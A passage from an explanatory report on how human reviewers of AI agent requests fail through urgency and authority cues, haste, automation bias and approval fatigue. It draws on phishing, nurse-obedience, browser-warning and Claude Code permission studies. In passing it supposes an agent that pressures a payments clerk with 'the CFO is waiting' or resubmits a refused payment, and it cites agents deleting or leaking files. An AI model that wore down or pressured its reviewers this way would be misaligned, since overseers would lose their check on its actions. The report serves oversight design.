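These estimates improve on a simple comparison of templates because Hydari and colleagues compared people who received the same next email. But the similarity result depends on a few pairs of campaigns. Three campaigns in a row used the same combination of authority, urgency and internal context, and at least seven of the 17 used authority and urgency together. It's hard to know how much of the pattern comes from the cues and how much from other things similar emails share.

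The training page also mattered. When it had none of the features the researchers looked for, a click raised the chance of clicking next time by about 6 percentage points. The effect nearly vanished when the page addressed the emotions or mental shortcuts involved and also urged people to report suspicious messages. However, every campaign that used the emotional framing also used curiosity in its email, so the page may not account for the whole difference.

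If the same process occurs at the payment checkpoint, an assistant that ends every request with "the CFO is waiting" could be worse than one that varies its wording. A clerk who approves a bad payment also gets no training page, and may not learn about the mistake for months. Both points are extrapolations from email to payments, but they are a reason to check the logs for stock phrases that recur in requests the clerk should have denied.

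### Nurses and a doctor's order

Phishing studies measure how people respond to unsolicited messages. Two hospital experiments are closer to a reviewer's situation because they tested people whose job was to act on instructions and who were the last check before a dangerous action.

In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*, Hofling, Brotzman and colleagues (1966) described an experiment in which a man who introduced himself as a doctor telephoned nurses working alone on a ward and ordered 20 mg of an unfamiliar drug for a patient. The label on the bottle gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. Hospital rules prohibited orders by telephone, the ward had not cleared the drug for use, and the nurses did not know the caller. Of 22 nurses, 21 set out to give the capsules, which were actually harmless, before an observer stopped them.

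The researchers also described the situation to other nurses and asked what they would do. Ten of 12 qualified nurses and all 21 student nurses said that they would refuse. This suggests that a questionnaire is an unreliable way to assess a checkpoint. Clerks who say that they would never release a payment just because the CFO was waiting are probably sincere, but their answers are weak evidence of what they will do under that pressure.

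Rank and Jacobson (1977) got nearly the opposite result in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*. They also had a doctor order an overdose by telephone, about three times the usual dose, but the drug was Valium, which the nurses knew well. The order came in the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff, and the nurses were free to talk to colleagues. Only two of the 18 nurses prepared to give the drug as ordered.

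Compliance was therefore 95% in Hofling and colleagues' experiment and 11% in Rank and Jacobson's. The samples are small, with 22 nurses in the first, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to nearly 100% for the first experiment and from about 1% to 35% for the second.

The difference is harder to explain, because Rank and Jacobson changed the drug, the caller and the nurses' access to colleagues at the same time. Eleven years had also passed, during which nurses may have become more willing to question doctors. In signal detection terms, knowing the drug should raise sensitivity, because a nurse who gives Valium every week can see immediately that the dose is wrong. Talking to a colleague could also raise sensitivity, since the colleague might spot what the nurse missed, or it could lower the denial threshold, because it's easier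 to refuse a doctor when someone else agrees with you.

Hofling and colleagues' interviews suggest that both could matter. About half the nurses later said they had noticed the dose was too high. Training those nurses to read labels would have done little good, since they saw the problem and carried on. The others apparently missed it and might have benefited from a clearer warning. People's explanations after an embarrassing experiment aren't fully reliable, so the true split may not have been even.

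Neither experiment isolates the effect of authority, because neither included a group of nurses who received the same order from someone without a doctor's standing. Hofling and colleagues' caller was also in a hurry. He said he would be on the ward shortly to sign the order and wanted the drug to have started working by then. As with the clerk's request, the nurses received authority and urgency in the same message.

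Even so, the contrast is useful to a company that runs a payment checkpoint. Its clerk is more like Hofling and colleagues' nurses when handling an unfamiliar type of payment alone at the end of the day. If a colleague is at the next desk and the supplier normally bills about $4,000, so that $48,000 looks wrong, the clerk is more like Rank and Jacobson's nurses. The company can change how familiar its clerks are with a payment and whether they work alone without settling how much a mention of the CFO influences them.

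### From clicks to approvals

The click rates from these studies can't reliably predict how many bad requests a reviewer will approve. In Hydari and colleagues' data, 12.5% of emails drew a click, but only about 3% led to someone submitting a username and password in the campaigns that recorded it. Many people who click evidently stop when they see the page that opens. When the clerk approves a payment, the money goes out, and there may be no later chance to reconsider. Reviewers who understand that may well be more careful than people reading email. But approving payments is the clerk's job, and nearly all the payments are legitimate, so the clerk starts out expecting to say yes.

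A click also depends on somebody opening the email. Where the university recorded opens, people opened only 35% of its simulated phishing messages. An urgent subject line could therefore raise clicks by getting more people to open the message, without affecting their judgement. At a checkpoint, the clerk has to deal with every request, so that part of the effect would disappear, though an urgent label could still affect which one the clerk opens first.

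The source of the message matters too. Tóth and colleagues found slightly more unsafe actions when emails seemed to come from inside the company. Moody, Galletta and Dunn (2017), also summarised by Hydari and colleagues, provide better evidence. In an experiment with 595 students, they varied the sender separately from the type of link and found that people were more susceptible when they knew the sender. An assistant that has handled the company's invoices for a year is a known sender with a long record of honest requests. The clerk has little reason to be as suspicious of its claims as of a stranger's email, even when the assistant is only repeating what a stranger wrote.

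Most of these studies also don't impose actual time pressure, since someone reading a phishing email can usually take as long as they like. In *Email fraud*, Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019) found that people made more errors when asked to judge emails more quickly.

Perhaps the most important difference is that employees lose nothing by ignoring the urgency in a simulated phishing email, which is always false, whereas urgency at a checkpoint is often real. In the earlier example of an auditor's log sample, 51 of the 60 urgent requests had some record supporting the urgency. A clerk trained to treat every deadline as a sign of fraud would delay those 51 along with the other nine, and some suppliers would be paid late.

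## What real and false deadlines do to judgement

Unlike most people reading a phishing email, the clerk at the payment checkpoint may really be short of time. If the clerk wrongly approves a request marked "before 5 pm", they may have had too little time to check the supplier's bank details, or they may have had plenty of time but hurried because of the wording. Sending requests earlier or adding staff would help only in the first case.

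### Time available and time required

Suppose checking a new bank account properly takes ten minutes, because the clerk has to look up the supplier's phone number and call. At 4:20 pm, with nothing else in the queue, the clerk has 40 minutes before the 5 pm cutoff. If 19 other payments have the same cutoff and five of the 20 need a call, the calls alone take 50 minutes.

An operator can measure time pressure by dividing the time a review requires by the time available. If the result is above 1, reviewers can't do the check as designed, regardless of any claimed urgency. Timing some careful reviews during a quiet period would give a better estimate of the time required than logs from busy periods, because rushed reviewers skip steps, which makes the check look quicker than it is.

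A safe default solves only part of the problem. If the clerk runs out of time and the system blocks the remaining payments, no bad payment goes out, but some honest suppliers go unpaid. A clerk who wants to avoid that will review faster.

### How haste produces errors

Psychologists often explain choices between two options with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of evidence. Each detail the clerk notices moves the total a little towards "approve", as a familiar invoice number would, or towards "deny", as an unfamiliar account number would. The clerk decides when the total reaches one of two bounds, one for approving and one for denying.

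In the simplest version, the total starts midway between the bounds, and a is the distance from there to each of them. The drift rate, v, is how fast the evidence moves on average towards the right answer. The noise, s, is how much the total jumps around on the way, which is why it sometimes hits the wrong bound. The formulas are:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2av/s²))

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

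Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in brackets grows.

Suppose a request is unsafe, so the right answer is "deny", and take invented values of 0.3 for v and 1 for s. With the bounds at a distance of 4, 2av is 2.4 and exp(2.4) is about 11. The clerk wrongly approves about 1 unsafe request in 12, or 8%, and takes 11.1 seconds on average. A clerk in a hurry settles for less evidence, so the bounds are closer. At a distance of 2, wrong approvals rise to 23% and the average time falls to 3.6 seconds.

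Extra time has diminishing returns. Going from 3.6 to 11.1 seconds prevents about 15 wrong approvals per 100 unsafe requests. Moving the bounds out to 6 raises the average time to 18.9 seconds and lowers wrong approvals to about 3%, so nearly eight more seconds prevent only about six more wrong approvals per 100.

Most approval software could record decision times, which could help show whether wrong approvals come from haste or from a screen that lacks the evidence the clerk needs. In the model, errors from missing evidence are slower. Suppose the clerk is in no hurry, but the assistant's summary has dropped the supplier's odd email address, so the evidence accumulates half as fast. With v at 0.15 and the bounds at 4, the clerk wrongly approves 23% of unsafe requests, the same share as the hurried clerk, but takes 14.3 seconds instead of 3.6.

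These times are not forecasts. Researchers have mostly used the model for simple choices that take a few seconds at most, whereas a clerk checking a payment has to look for evidence.

### Adding a lean towards approval

A clerk who has just approved 200 harmless payments probably doesn't start the next one midway between the bounds. The model represents this by moving the starting point. If x is how far the start has moved towards "approve", the chance of wrongly approving an unsafe request is:

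1 − [1 − exp(−2v(a − x)/s²)] / [1 − exp(−4av/s²)]

Starting halfway towards "approve" raises wrong approvals from 8% to 30% for the unhurried clerk, and from 23% to 50% for the hurried one. The table also includes safe requests, on the assumption that their evidence moves towards "approve" as fast as that on unsafe requests moves towards "deny".

| Clerk | Average time on an unsafe request | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | d′ | c |
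|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried, no lean | 11.1 seconds | 8% | 92% | 2.8 | 0 |
| Hurried, no lean | 3.6 seconds | 23% | 77% | 1.5 | 0 |
| Unhurried, leaning towards approval | 12.1 seconds | 30% | 98% | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Hurried, leaning towards approval | 3.3 seconds | 50% | 92% | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Haste and a lean leave different traces. Haste cuts the clerk's sensitivity and makes both kinds of error more common. A lean raises the denial threshold, so the clerk approves more of everything. (The bounds in this model are not the same thing as the denial threshold. They set how much evidence the clerk wants before deciding either way.)

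Haste alone adds about 15 percentage points to unsafe approvals and the lean toward approval alone adds about 21, but together they add 42, more than the sum. They can also mask each other's effects. The hurried, leaning clerk approves 92% of legitimate requests, the same as the careful one, so a manager who watches only for delayed suppliers would see nothing wrong while unsafe approvals rose from 8% to 50%.

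Giving this clerk more time would bring unsafe approvals down to 30%, and removing the lean without adding time would bring them down to 23%. The company would have to do both to get back to 8%.

### Evidence from hurried choices

*Think fast! The implications of emphasizing urgency in decision-making* reanalyses six data sets from earlier experiments. When fitted with the diffusion model, the data suggest that people told to hurry do move their bounds closer, and also spend less time on everything outside the decision itself, such as pressing the button. A rival model fitted to the same data led to different conclusions. Researchers still disagree about whether urging people to be quick also makes them worse at taking in evidence, so an auditor shouldn't assume that haste affects only the bounds.

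The choice in *Under Pressure*, a small study of gambling decisions, is more like an approval, because participants could accept or reject each bet. When the experimenters made the decision more urgent, people accepted 17% of the bad bets, up from 13%, and 68% of the good ones, down from 76%. If rejecting a bad bet counts as a hit, d′ falls from about 1.8 to 1.4 on those averages, while c stays close to −0.2. People became worse at telling good bets from bad ones, even though they answered only about an eighth of a second sooner, but they didn't become more willing to say yes.

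This might also explain why Jones and colleagues found that people made more errors when they had to judge emails quickly. A company that expects urgency to cause only wrongful approvals could overlook part of the damage, because a rushed clerk will also block some legitimate payments.

There is also some evidence that a bias toward one option affects choices more under time pressure. In the experiments in *Urgency Promotes Affective Disengagement*, people saw a face or a picture of food before choosing between abstract images. The picture affected their choices when they had a deadline. Without a deadline, it had no significant effect on what they chose or how fast, although traces of its influence remained in their eye movements. The paper proposes that the picture shifted the starting point of the decision, but that this shift mattered only under urgency.

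This is more extreme than the table above, where a lean does plenty of harm even without hurry. If reviewers behave like those participants, a clerk's habit of approving could be almost invisible on a quiet morning and become obvious only at 4:20 pm. But choosing which abstract image you prefer is very different from approving a payment, and no choice in that experiment could be wrong.

Haste may also change what people look at. Time pressure is known to strengthen framing effects, in which people choose differently depending on how the same options are described. Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, attribute the stronger effect to shifts in early visual attention and to the ways people adapt their decision process when time is short, rather than to unchecked fast emotional reactions, a popular explanation. If they are right, a hurried clerk will depend more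 on whatever catches the eye first, which could well be "before 5 pm" on the assistant's screen.

### Deadlines that shouldn't matter

The wording of a request can make people hurry even when it doesn't reflect how much time they have. Plonski, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *How much time to figure out how to get where?*, tested this by varying the wording and the time separately. They analysed data from 226 people who planned and traced routes on unfamiliar maps for a small bonus per map. Each person had either 35 or 25 minutes for the whole task, and had to sit through waits that averaged either 10 or 50 seconds. Before each map, they saw a randomly chosen message, either "not urgent" or "urgent, hurry up!!!", and the urgent maps came with a red timer that counted upwards.

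The urgent message was unrelated to how much time was left, but it made people report more stress and start tracing sooner. Having ten fewer minutes or longer waits didn't raise stress. The comparison slightly favours the message, because each person saw both messages but only one time limit, so someone with 25 minutes couldn't know that others had 35. Reviewers are in a similar position, since they rarely know how much time a decision ought to get.

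The best-known evidence that a deadline can lead people to make a worse choice, rather than just start sooner, is Zhu et al. (2018), *The Mere Urgency Effect*. The Press Herald describes one of the paper's experiments, which involved 124 people. One group chose between writing a product review for three Hershey's Kisses and writing another for five, and nearly everyone picked the five. The researchers told another group that they had to complete the three-Kiss review within 10 minutes or the five-Kiss review within 24 hours. In that group, 31% chose the more urgent task with the smaller reward.

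The researchers got a similar result with money. People who felt especially busy were much more likely to choose the urgent task, so a reviewer with sixty requests to clear may be at greater risk. But the busyness result comes from surveys, so it can't show that a heavier workload would make the same person more susceptible.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of these experiments. That is a reason for some caution, because only around half of the positive findings in social science papers from that period have held up when other researchers repeated the studies.

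Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, found that a sales screen telling consumers they must act now didn't make them more likely to buy, which seems to contradict Zhu et al. The screen was one of the dark patterns they tested. Dark patterns are interfaces that confuse or manipulate people into doing things they wouldn't otherwise do, such as buying a service they don't want.

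The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Zhu et al. asked people to choose between two tasks that both earned a reward, so the deadline only had to draw them from one worthwhile task to another, at a loss of just two chocolates. Online shoppers can choose to buy nothing, and a deadline gives them no reason to want the product. They have also seen many "limited time" offers that weren't limited, whereas the people in the chocolate experiment had little reason to doubt the researchers. No experiment has tested these explanations against each other.

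The clerk's situation partly resembles both. Choosing which request to open first is like choosing between the two tasks, so a false deadline could easily lead the clerk to open a $300 invoice before a $48,000 one that needed more care. Deciding whether to approve a request is a yes-or-no choice, like the one on the sales screen, so the deadline may have little effect by itself. But the clerk is more likely to believe a familiar assistant than a shopper is to believe an advertisement.

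Asking repeatedly may work better than naming a deadline. Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* that pestering alone can get some people to accept an undesirable term. An agent that resubmits a refused payment could have the same effect without mentioning a deadline.

Giving reviewers very long deadlines can also cause problems. Medical Xpress (2018) reports on a companion paper by one of the same researchers, in which a distant deadline made a task seem harder and people more likely to put it off or quit. A clerk with a week to review a payment might leave it until the last afternoon, which would bring the time pressure back.

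### AI advice against the clock

Researchers have also run several experiments on how people use AI advice under time pressure, and the results conflict.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues gave online participants a series of logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicine to sick aliens. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a passable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance, or how often people gave the same answer as the AI when its answer wasn't the best one. Some participants saw the recommendation before answering, and others had to answer first.

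In an experiment with 159 people, each participant worked both with and without timers on the screen. Among those who saw the recommendation first, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people who had worked with the timers kept up the faster pace after the timers disappeared, so the researchers ran another experiment, with 316 people, in which each participant had timers either throughout or not at all. In that experiment, the timers significantly increased overreliance among people who saw the recommendation first.

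If a rushed morning makes a clerk quicker all afternoon, a false deadline will also damage the review of later requests. Comparing the same clerk's urgent and ordinary requests could then make urgency look less harmful than it is.

The timers in this study didn't reduce the time people had. Everyone in the larger experiment had the same 20 minutes. A second timer showed a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, but when it ran out, the numbers only turned red and went negative. It was much closer to an urgency cue than to a real limit, and people still accepted more bad advice. A countdown on an approval screen could have the same effect, even if the operator added it only to be helpful.

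The order of events also mattered. In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, summarised in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), people saw an AI prediction at the start, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. Time pressure therefore increased reliance on the AI. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) found what looks like the opposite, that people were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer for their final decision.

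Mastrianni and colleagues point out that people in the experiment by Cao and colleagues had already given their own answer before they saw the AI's, which could reconcile these findings. In both cases, people short of time stuck with whatever came first. The drift-diffusion model would describe this as a starting point that has already moved, with bounds too close for later evidence to move it back. At most checkpoints, the assistant's proposal comes first, so haste should favour it.

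None of those participants was an expert. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. They had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

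The researchers counted how often an expert started on the right side of a 25% cutoff, which matters for some genetic tests, and then moved to the wrong side along with a mistaken AI. The rate was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) each.

The countdown did make the experts follow the AI more. On a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it, average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55. When the AI led experts across the cutoff, their answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. In a later analysis of the same experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) estimated that the countdown raised the weight experts gave the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48 and lowered the weight they gave their own earlier estimate from 0.57 to 0.50.

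The identical 7% rates are weaker evidence than they look. With so few cases, the true rate could have risen by about four percentage points without the experiment detecting it. The 7% is also a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so when the AI was wrong, experts adopted its error more than 7% of the time. And since nobody made a second estimate without the AI, some of the switches may reflect normal variation between attempts. The uncertain result at the 25% cutoff is more relevant to a checkpoint, because an approval is also a yes-or-no decision.

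The AI also reduced the experts' errors. When they worked alone, their average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points under the countdown. With the AI, it was 11.7 without the countdown and 12.2 with it. Relying on a system that is usually right is a reasonable way to cope with too little time. Mastrianni and colleagues had 35 surgeons, physicians and other trauma staff make quick decisions about simulated patients. They did better with AI information and recommendations than with no AI, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. But all of these participants had limited time, so the experiment can't show what effect the time limit itself had.

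Earlier research is also inconsistent. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and a 2022 study in which it made them depend less. The effect seems to depend on the task, and perhaps on whether checking the machine is slower than doing the work yourself. If it is, a person in a hurry will skip the check. For example, a hurried clerk might approve a payment in a second rather than spend ten minutes checking it.

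In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues simulated an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms while a robot offered to guide people out. All 26 participants followed it, although half of them had seen the same robot guide them badly a few minutes earlier. Everyone in the experiment faced the alarm, so we don't know how many would have followed the robot without it, and the result doesn't establish that urgency overrides good sense, as is often claimed. It does show that recently seeing a system make mistakes may not stop people from trusting it. A clerk who caught an AI assistant in an error on Monday could still go along with it when a deadline is close on Thursday.

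None of these experiments tested how urgency or authority wording in an AI agent's own request affects approvals, and no published study seems to have done so. The timers in the alien puzzles are probably the closest comparison to the clerk's request, but in the puzzles the AI gave advice instead of asking for approval, the urgency came from the screen instead of the AI, and there was no $48,000 at stake.

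## How volume and repetition wear reviewers down

By 4:20 pm, the clerk at the payment checkpoint may have approved dozens of requests, nearly all of them harmless. The clerk may then start checking requests less carefully, which is called approval fatigue. This could lead the clerk to approve a bad payment even if the assistant never mentioned a deadline, so an auditor needs to know how well reviewers handle ordinary requests before blaming urgency for a mistake.

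The most direct evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It can ask the user to approve each command before running it, so a developer may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers the company hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

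The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, an AI model that judges commands before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they blocked.

Judging by those figures, the testers would have added very little to the automated check. It missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, so the commands it missed were evidently harder for people to catch too.

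Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people and may not be due to fatigue, the obvious explanation. Someone who reads every prompt gets through fewer in an hour, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have included more people who had been clicking quickly from the start.

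Even if fatigue explains the whole drop, it can't explain why testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, unless they brought a habit of approving from their normal work. A gradual loss of skill might also contribute. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a system does by itself, the less its operators practice the skills they need when it fails. A developer who has spent a year approving commands instead of writing them may be worse at spotting a bad one, even when rested.

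### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Five months earlier, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93%. The company takes the 97% rate as a sign that many users are "clicking through reflexively".

Reviewers may well be worn down, but the approval rate is poor evidence of it because, as with accuracy, rare mistakes hardly affect it. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, catching every dangerous one instead of none lowers the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. A reviewer who denies 3% of prompts might be catching every dangerous command along with many harmless ones, or might be missing all the dangerous ones.

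The approval rate also depends on how often the software asks. In *Alice in Warningland*, a 2013 study of browser security warnings, Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one suspicious website but visits another nine times despite the warning. If the browser remembered the first exception, it would record two decisions, 50% of them to continue. If it asked every time, the same behavior would produce ten decisions, 90% of them to continue. An operator who adds a "don't ask again" button could likewise see the approval rate fall without anyone becoming more careful.

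Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they don't approve everything they see. But people often reject a plan because they want to change it, whereas there is usually nothing to improve in a command that runs tests. Users would probably reject plans more often than single commands even if they never got tired.

The tester study is more informative because the vendor knew which commands were dangerous. But it includes no figure for how often testers blocked safe commands, so an auditor can't calculate d′ or c from it. For a rough estimate, suppose that early in a session testers denied 3% of safe commands, the same as the share of all prompts that Claude Code users deny. Together with the 17% of dangerous commands they blocked, that gives a c of about 1.4, which is very lenient. If they had then lost all ability to tell safe from dangerous but kept the same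 threshold, they would have denied about 8% of all commands. They later blocked only 5% of dangerous commands, so their threshold must have risen as well.

This conclusion holds as long as testers denied more than about 1% of safe commands early on. If it is right, teaching tired reviewers to recognise dangerous commands would solve only part of the problem.

### How far the tester study applies

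The testers worked in an environment that existed only for the study, and their own projects were never at risk. Earlier research on browser warnings suggests this matters. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 experiment by Schechter et al. in which 53% of participants continued past a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords instead of playing a role did so. In a later laboratory study, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they either felt safe or wanted to finish the task. A clerk who might have to explain a missing $48,000 could be much more careful than Anthropic's testers.

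Other features of the study should have made the testers' job easier. They knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were more obviously dangerous than a well-forged invoice. The approval rate also seems to vary a lot with the set-up. In a short simulated task from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed every action approved 40% of the actions that went beyond what the user wanted, compared with 86% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

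Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, since it published the study to justify making the automated check the default. In March it wrote more cautiously that the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The tester study doesn't contradict that, because it compares the check with typical reviewers.

The company also examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But people weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in what they were working on.

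The tester study also didn't vary urgency or authority wording, so it can't show whether "before 5 pm" would have made the testers do worse. But it does suggest that such an effect could be hard to measure. If tired reviewers already approve 95% of dangerous requests, an urgency cue can raise that rate by at most five percentage points, so an experiment late in a long session might find almost no effect of urgency.

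### What fatigue costs over a year

Suppose a company has 20 reviewers who each handle 60 prompts a day, 250 days a year. Together they handle 300,000 prompts a year. If 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, that makes 300 a year, and each reviewer sees one about every 17 working days.

Reviewers who caught 17% of them would stop 51, and those who caught 5% would stop 15. The company's real total would probably fall between the two, because only the last ten prompts of a 60-prompt day come after 50 others.

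Fatigue therefore makes this company's reviewers miss up to 36 more dangerous commands a year, which is a serious problem if each one could have wiped a database. But even reviewers who stayed fresh all day would approve 249 of the 300. Breaks and shorter shifts might be worthwhile, but to stop most of the dangerous commands, the company would need to change something else, such as what reviewers see or which commands reach them.

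### When people switch the prompts off

Too many prompts can also defeat a checkpoint by persuading people to remove it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, for example by deleting or leaking them. User review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions had gone through on automatic approval, often because the user had turned on a setting that allows everything without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. (Some reports involved both.)

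Most of these cases don't involve a tired person misreading a prompt. Zhong and colleagues argue that people accept the risk of automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In Anthropic's data, 25% of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. The 105 reports don't measure how often review fails, because people rarely post online about a bad command they caught.

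A payments clerk usually can't turn off the checkpoint, but a clerk with too many requests could ask a manager to exempt smaller payments from review.

Of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 34% said they had become less careful over time and 21% said they approved requests by default. Both figures are probably too low, since people don't like to admit to carelessness. One developer said that with three hours left to deliver a piece of work, "I'm not going to read anything." Real deadlines like this one often coincide with long queues, so it is hard to study fatigue from usage logs alone.

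### Older evidence from browsers and hospitals

Researchers studied this problem long before AI agents existed. In May and June 2013, Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People often heeded them, continuing past only 7% of malware warnings in Firefox and 23% in Chrome, and 9% of phishing warnings in Firefox and 18% in Chrome.

Chrome users ignored SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't verify a website's identity, much more often than malware and phishing warnings. They continued past 70% of the SSL warnings, compared with 33% in Firefox. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, but many SSL warnings come from harmless faults, such as a badly configured server. Chrome also repeated the SSL warning on every visit, while Firefox normally remembered that the user had accepted the risk. Akhawe and Felt suspected that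 fatigue explained some of the gap between the browsers. They also noted that Chrome gave users no way past the warning on some important sites, which could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

The clerk's requests are more like SSL warnings than malware warnings, because nearly all of them turn out to be fine. Approving them would therefore usually be sensible, which would make the habit hard to break.

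Hospitals have had a similar problem with software alerts for doctors and nurses. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations. People might receive more information than they can sort through, or they might respond less to an alert simply because they have seen it before.

The study used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and 2013, including more than 1.2 million reminders about care such as vaccinations and cancer screening. For each extra reminder per visit, clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders when there are three per visit would accept 14% with four and about 10% with five. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders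 that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. The researchers also found no general decline in responses to six newly introduced reminders. Responses clearly fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because many patients had already been vaccinated by late in the season. This fits the first explanation better than the second. If approval requests work the same way, sixty requests that each need a real decision might do less damage than thirty that include many pointless repeats.

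But the study compared clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders may have had more complicated patients. Ignoring a reminder is also often the right decision, unlike approving a fraudulent payment. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, which reports more recent interviews with hospital staff, identifies timing as another cause. Staff tended to dismiss alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. An approval prompt in the middle of a programming task interrupts people in a similar way.

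### A model in which more review is less safe

If reviewers get tired, sending them every request could do more harm than good. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simple model of a reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous action is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far, and C is the number they can handle before getting tired. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, 60% at the 45th request, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

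Turan labelled 83 of 125 actions that a coding agent might take as too risky to run without approval, then applied the model to all 125. Software gave each action a risk score, sent those above a cutoff to the simulated reviewer, and ran the rest immediately. A dangerous action could therefore run if the software didn't send it for review or if the tired reviewer approved it.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that got through at that setting | Dangerous actions that got through with everything sent |
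|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As the software sends more actions for review, safety improves at first and then gets worse. Sending fewer routine actions also gave some protection against a deliberate attempt to exhaust the reviewer. When a malicious action followed 50 routine ones, it got through 40% of the time if the software had sent 88% of the routine actions for review, and never if it had sent 26%. With enough routine actions, though, even the reviewer who was sent only 26% of them got tired.

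Turan stresses that this is a model and that nobody has fitted it to real reviewers. The fall in safety depends partly on the assumption that people tire in this way and partly on the software being able to sort actions by risk. Even the exhausted reviewer in the model catches one dangerous action in five, while an action that skips review gets no check. If the software chose actions at random, sending more of them to review would always catch more dangerous ones, so sending fewer helps only when the ones left out are mostly safe.

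The model's fresh reviewer is also perfect, and its exhausted one catches 20%, which is better than Anthropic's testers managed early in their sessions, so the testers' rates give a less optimistic estimate. In the example of 300,000 prompts, suppose software sent only some of them for review, few enough that reviewers caught 17% of the dangerous ones they saw instead of 5%. The software would have to include at least 29% of the dangerous prompts to match the 15 catches from sending everything to tired reviewers. If it included 90% of them, reviewers would catch about 46, three times as many but still a small share of the 300.

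### Does an urgent label wake reviewers up?

A company might try to counter fatigue by marking some requests with a red "urgent" label. A clerk clicking through routine payments might pause at the label because it looks different. But if it appears all the time, the clerk might stop noticing it, even when the deadline is real.

Some evidence supports the first idea. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write files, delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Claude Code's users also reject some plans, which shows that people who approve nearly every command can still object to a different kind of request.

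However, none of this is evidence about urgency. A request to delete files gives people a reason to be suspicious, whereas an "urgent" label only gives them a reason to hurry. In the map experiment by Plonski and colleagues, an urgent message made people start sooner. An urgent label could get the clerk's attention but lead them to approve the request immediately, without checking the bank details.

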